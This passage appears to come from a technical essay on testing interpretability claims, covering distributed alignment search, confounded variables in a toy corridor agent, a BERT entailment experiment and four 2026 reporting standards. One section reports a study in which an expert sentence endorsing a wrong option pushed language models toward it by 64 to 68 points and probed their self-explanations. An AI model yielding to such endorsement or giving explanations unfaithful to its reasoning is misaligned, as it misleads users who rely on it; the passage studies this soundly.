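Only the score on the distinguishing pairs bears on the claim. With two possible outputs, the coin's score and the door's score on these pairs add up to 100%. With more outputs, the team should also report how often the answer matched neither.

A score near 50% is ambiguous, because swapping a part that has no effect can produce it too. Take a source with the coin on the left and the door on the right. If everything in the base is on the left, an agent unaffected by the swap keeps walking left and matches the coin label. If everything in the base is on the right, the agent keeps walking right and matches the door label. The team can resolve this by splitting the distinguishing pairs according to whether the coin label requires the agent to change direction:

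| What the swapped part does | Matches coin label when it requires a change | Matches coin label when it requires no change |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the coin's side and controls the agent | 100% | 100% |
| Has no effect | 0% | 100% |
| Carries the door's side and controls the agent | 0% | 0% |

The number of different source episodes matters as well as the number of pairs. If all 100 distinguishing pairs use the same three source episodes, a quirk in one episode could determine a third of the score.

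### Compare with the whole state and an untrained network

The fourth check concerns how much of the result comes from the search. DAS can find a direction that changes the output more than copying the whole state does, and this may not show up in IIA, so the team should report the size of the effect for both interventions. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a published sentiment direction that scored 109.8% on a scale where copying the whole state scores 100%.

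The other comparison is to run the same search on a network with the same architecture and random weights. If that search also reaches about 98%, the original score is not evidence that the trained network learned the variable.

On ordinary pairs, neither comparison can favour the coin over the door, because the two have the same labels. Copying the whole state becomes informative on distinguishing pairs. In the corridor without a lamp, it should make the agent do whatever it does in the source episode. If copying the whole state makes the agent follow the door, but swapping the learned direction makes it follow the coin, the search has probably found a pathway that the agent doesn't normally use.

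### Test whether the part splits

A part of the state can pass all the earlier checks against one rival and still be misnamed if it holds several simpler variables from which the network could compute the reported one. Geiger and colleagues' BERT experiment, mentioned earlier as a case of a misleading name, shows how to test for this.

The full high-level model has a variable for whether one word entails the other and another for negation, which appears in about half the sentence pairs and reverses the answer. For example, "sitars" entails "instruments", but people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments.

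These are the scores in the ninth layer with 256 dimensions for each variable:

| High-level variable | IIA |
|---|---|
| Negation and word entailment | 1.00 |
| Word entailment alone | 1.00 |
| Identity of one word | 0.96 |
| Identity of one word, searching only inside the entailment part | 0.98 |

The third row already gave reason for caution, because a rival that leaves all the reasoning to later layers scored almost as well. The fourth row comes from the second search, which looked for a 128-dimensional piece of the entailment part.

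Suppose the base words are "dog" and "animal", and the source's second word is "poodle". Copying only that word's identity should give the answer for "dog" and "poodle", which is that "dog" doesn't entail "poodle". Unlike the same test on the network that compares pairs of objects, the second search nearly always succeeded. It should have done badly if the 256 dimensions stored only a yes or no for entailment, because no part of them could then carry the word "poodle".

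The conclusion is limited because the scores are the best of three runs, measured on the pairs used to train the rotations, and because Geiger and colleagues ran the splitting test only in the ninth layer. In the eleventh layer, entailment again scored 1.00 with 256 dimensions while word identity fell to 0.88, so BERT may compute the entailment relation itself after the ninth layer.

In the corridor, this check can show that a part has two components, as in the AND agent, but training pairs still can't show which one represents the coin.

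### What four recent standards would catch

Four papers from 2026 propose general ways to make claims like the team's easier to test, but only some of these would expose a perfect correlation between the two variables.

#### Stating which explanations remain

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to state three things. The *estimand* is the quantity they want to know, the *intervention class* is the set of changes that could measure it, and the *equivalence class* is the set of explanations that their evidence can't separate. For the corridor agent, the estimand is whether it would turn round if only the coin moved. If the available interventions are swaps between ordinary episodes, the equivalence class contains both "coin" and "door", and a team that states this class correctly will see that its evidence can't tell them apart.

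The paper discusses almost the same case, in which sentiment and topic always change together in a dataset. A method that learns from those changes won't recover either one separately. Similarly, a feature that seems to track honesty may track formality if the two vary together in the examples used to name it. Joshi and colleagues recommend always reporting a feature's name together with those examples. In the corridor, the name "coin's side" would become "coin's side, in episodes where the coin and the door are together".

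Their proposal also ranks claims on a three-step ladder, but this would not catch the problem. The steps are association, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, 53.5% could be read as claiming more than the method supported. The figure was 47% when they excluded cases that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Language models classified the claims and agreed with one another only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

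The study's coding rules put DAS evidence on the second step of the ladder and claims using "represents" on the third, so they would flag "the network represents the coin". The team could avoid the flag by writing "changing the coin's side in the network changes where the agent walks". That claim matches the type of evidence, but the team still has no evidence for "coin" over "door". Joshi and colleagues treat this as a separate fault, an *identification gap*, which can remain even when the types of evidence and claim match.

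#### Listing the assumptions

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), a different paper with the same main title, proposes a disclosure rule borrowed from econometrics. Researchers should say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they should number their assumptions and give reasons for believing each one. For each core assumption, they should provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a description of the finding that would count against it. They should also explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

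Lin and Liu audited ten papers, including the one that introduced DAS, and found that none had a dedicated section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness or alignment as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions the claim required, and three more did so partly. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the practice is.

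In a second audit, two coders checked 30 papers and again found no section dedicated to assumptions. This is weak evidence, because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract rarely shows whether a paper has such a section.

The rule might not catch the correlation. For DAS, Lin and Liu list two assumptions that a high IIA leaves untested: that the search found a genuine alignment instead of a statistical artefact, and that the correspondence between the network and the high-level model survives interventions. A team could defend both on ordinary episodes without mentioning the door. Asking what finding would count against the claim is more promising, since one good answer is "the agent walks to the door when the coin is elsewhere", but someone on the team has to think of the door to give that answer.

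#### Scrambling the variable's labels

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes comparing every positive result with a control that removes the identity of the variable but keeps as much else as possible. The test case is a language model explaining its own answer. Each question came with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option, which raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. Eftekharizadeh then asked whether the computation behind the model's explanation depended on which option the expert had named.

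One control scrambles the labels for the named option and then fits a direction by the same procedure. A positive result requires, among other things, that this scrambled-label direction reproduce clearly less than half of the real direction's effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, the real direction had a larger effect than a random direction matched to the typical variation of the internal states, so a team that used only the random control would have accepted the result. But the scrambled-label direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the real direction's effect, which fails the requirement.

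A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the numerical criterion on one measure. But the edits along the real direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one. The larger edits could explain why it passed, so any report that uses such controls should state the size of the edits.

The scrambled control doesn't detect perfectly correlated variables, and this experiment contains a pair of them. The answer to be explained was always the option that the original sentence endorsed, so when Eftekharizadeh changed the endorsed option, the expert's agreement with that answer changed too. The paper acknowledges that the design can't separate these two changes. Having the model explain the correct answer could separate them. Because the expert always endorses a wrong option, the expert would still disagree with the answer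 when the endorsed option changed.

Scrambling fails in the corridor for the same reason. It disrupts the coin's labels and the door's labels identically, so the real direction would beat the scrambled one whichever object it tracked. The standard also explicitly requires the comparison to identify the variable named in the claim. The team's claim would fail that requirement, but the team couldn't tell this from the numbers in its results.

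#### Grouping inputs by which swaps succeed

*Bucketing the Good Apples* replaces the single IIA score with a description of which inputs a hypothesis works on. The method connects two inputs if swaps in both directions have the predicted results, then looks for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. Finally, it trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

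In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute "(p and q) or t" from three true-or-false conditions. One location seemed to hold the final answer, but its IIA was only about 0.78. In the largest group, "p and q" was false for most inputs. When "p and q" is false, the final answer equals t. In a later search, the researchers found that the location held t.

Within that group, t and the final answer are perfectly correlated. The method separated them because swaps between this group and the remaining inputs failed. If the dataset had contained only inputs where "p and q" was false, those failures would not have occurred, and the location would have appeared to represent the final answer perfectly.

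High scores within a group also need careful interpretation. In a subspace for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of around 98%. Swaps between cities that share a language don't change the language, so a part of the state with no effect on the answer could also score well.

On ordinary corridor episodes, the method would put every episode in one group, whether the variable is the coin or the door. Adding a few episodes that distinguish the two may not be enough, because the method first removes inputs that the network handles incorrectly. If correct behavior means reaching the coin, this step removes every episode in which an agent walks to the door instead.

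Even if the team keeps those episodes, the 98% threshold can hide them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 episodes are distinguishing, and the team labels a door-follower's controlling coordinate "coin". None of the 10 would be connected to any other episode, but 98.01% of all pairs would still be connected. The whole set would therefore qualify as a single group that the coin hypothesis explains well. The team should keep the distinguishing episodes and examine their connections separately.
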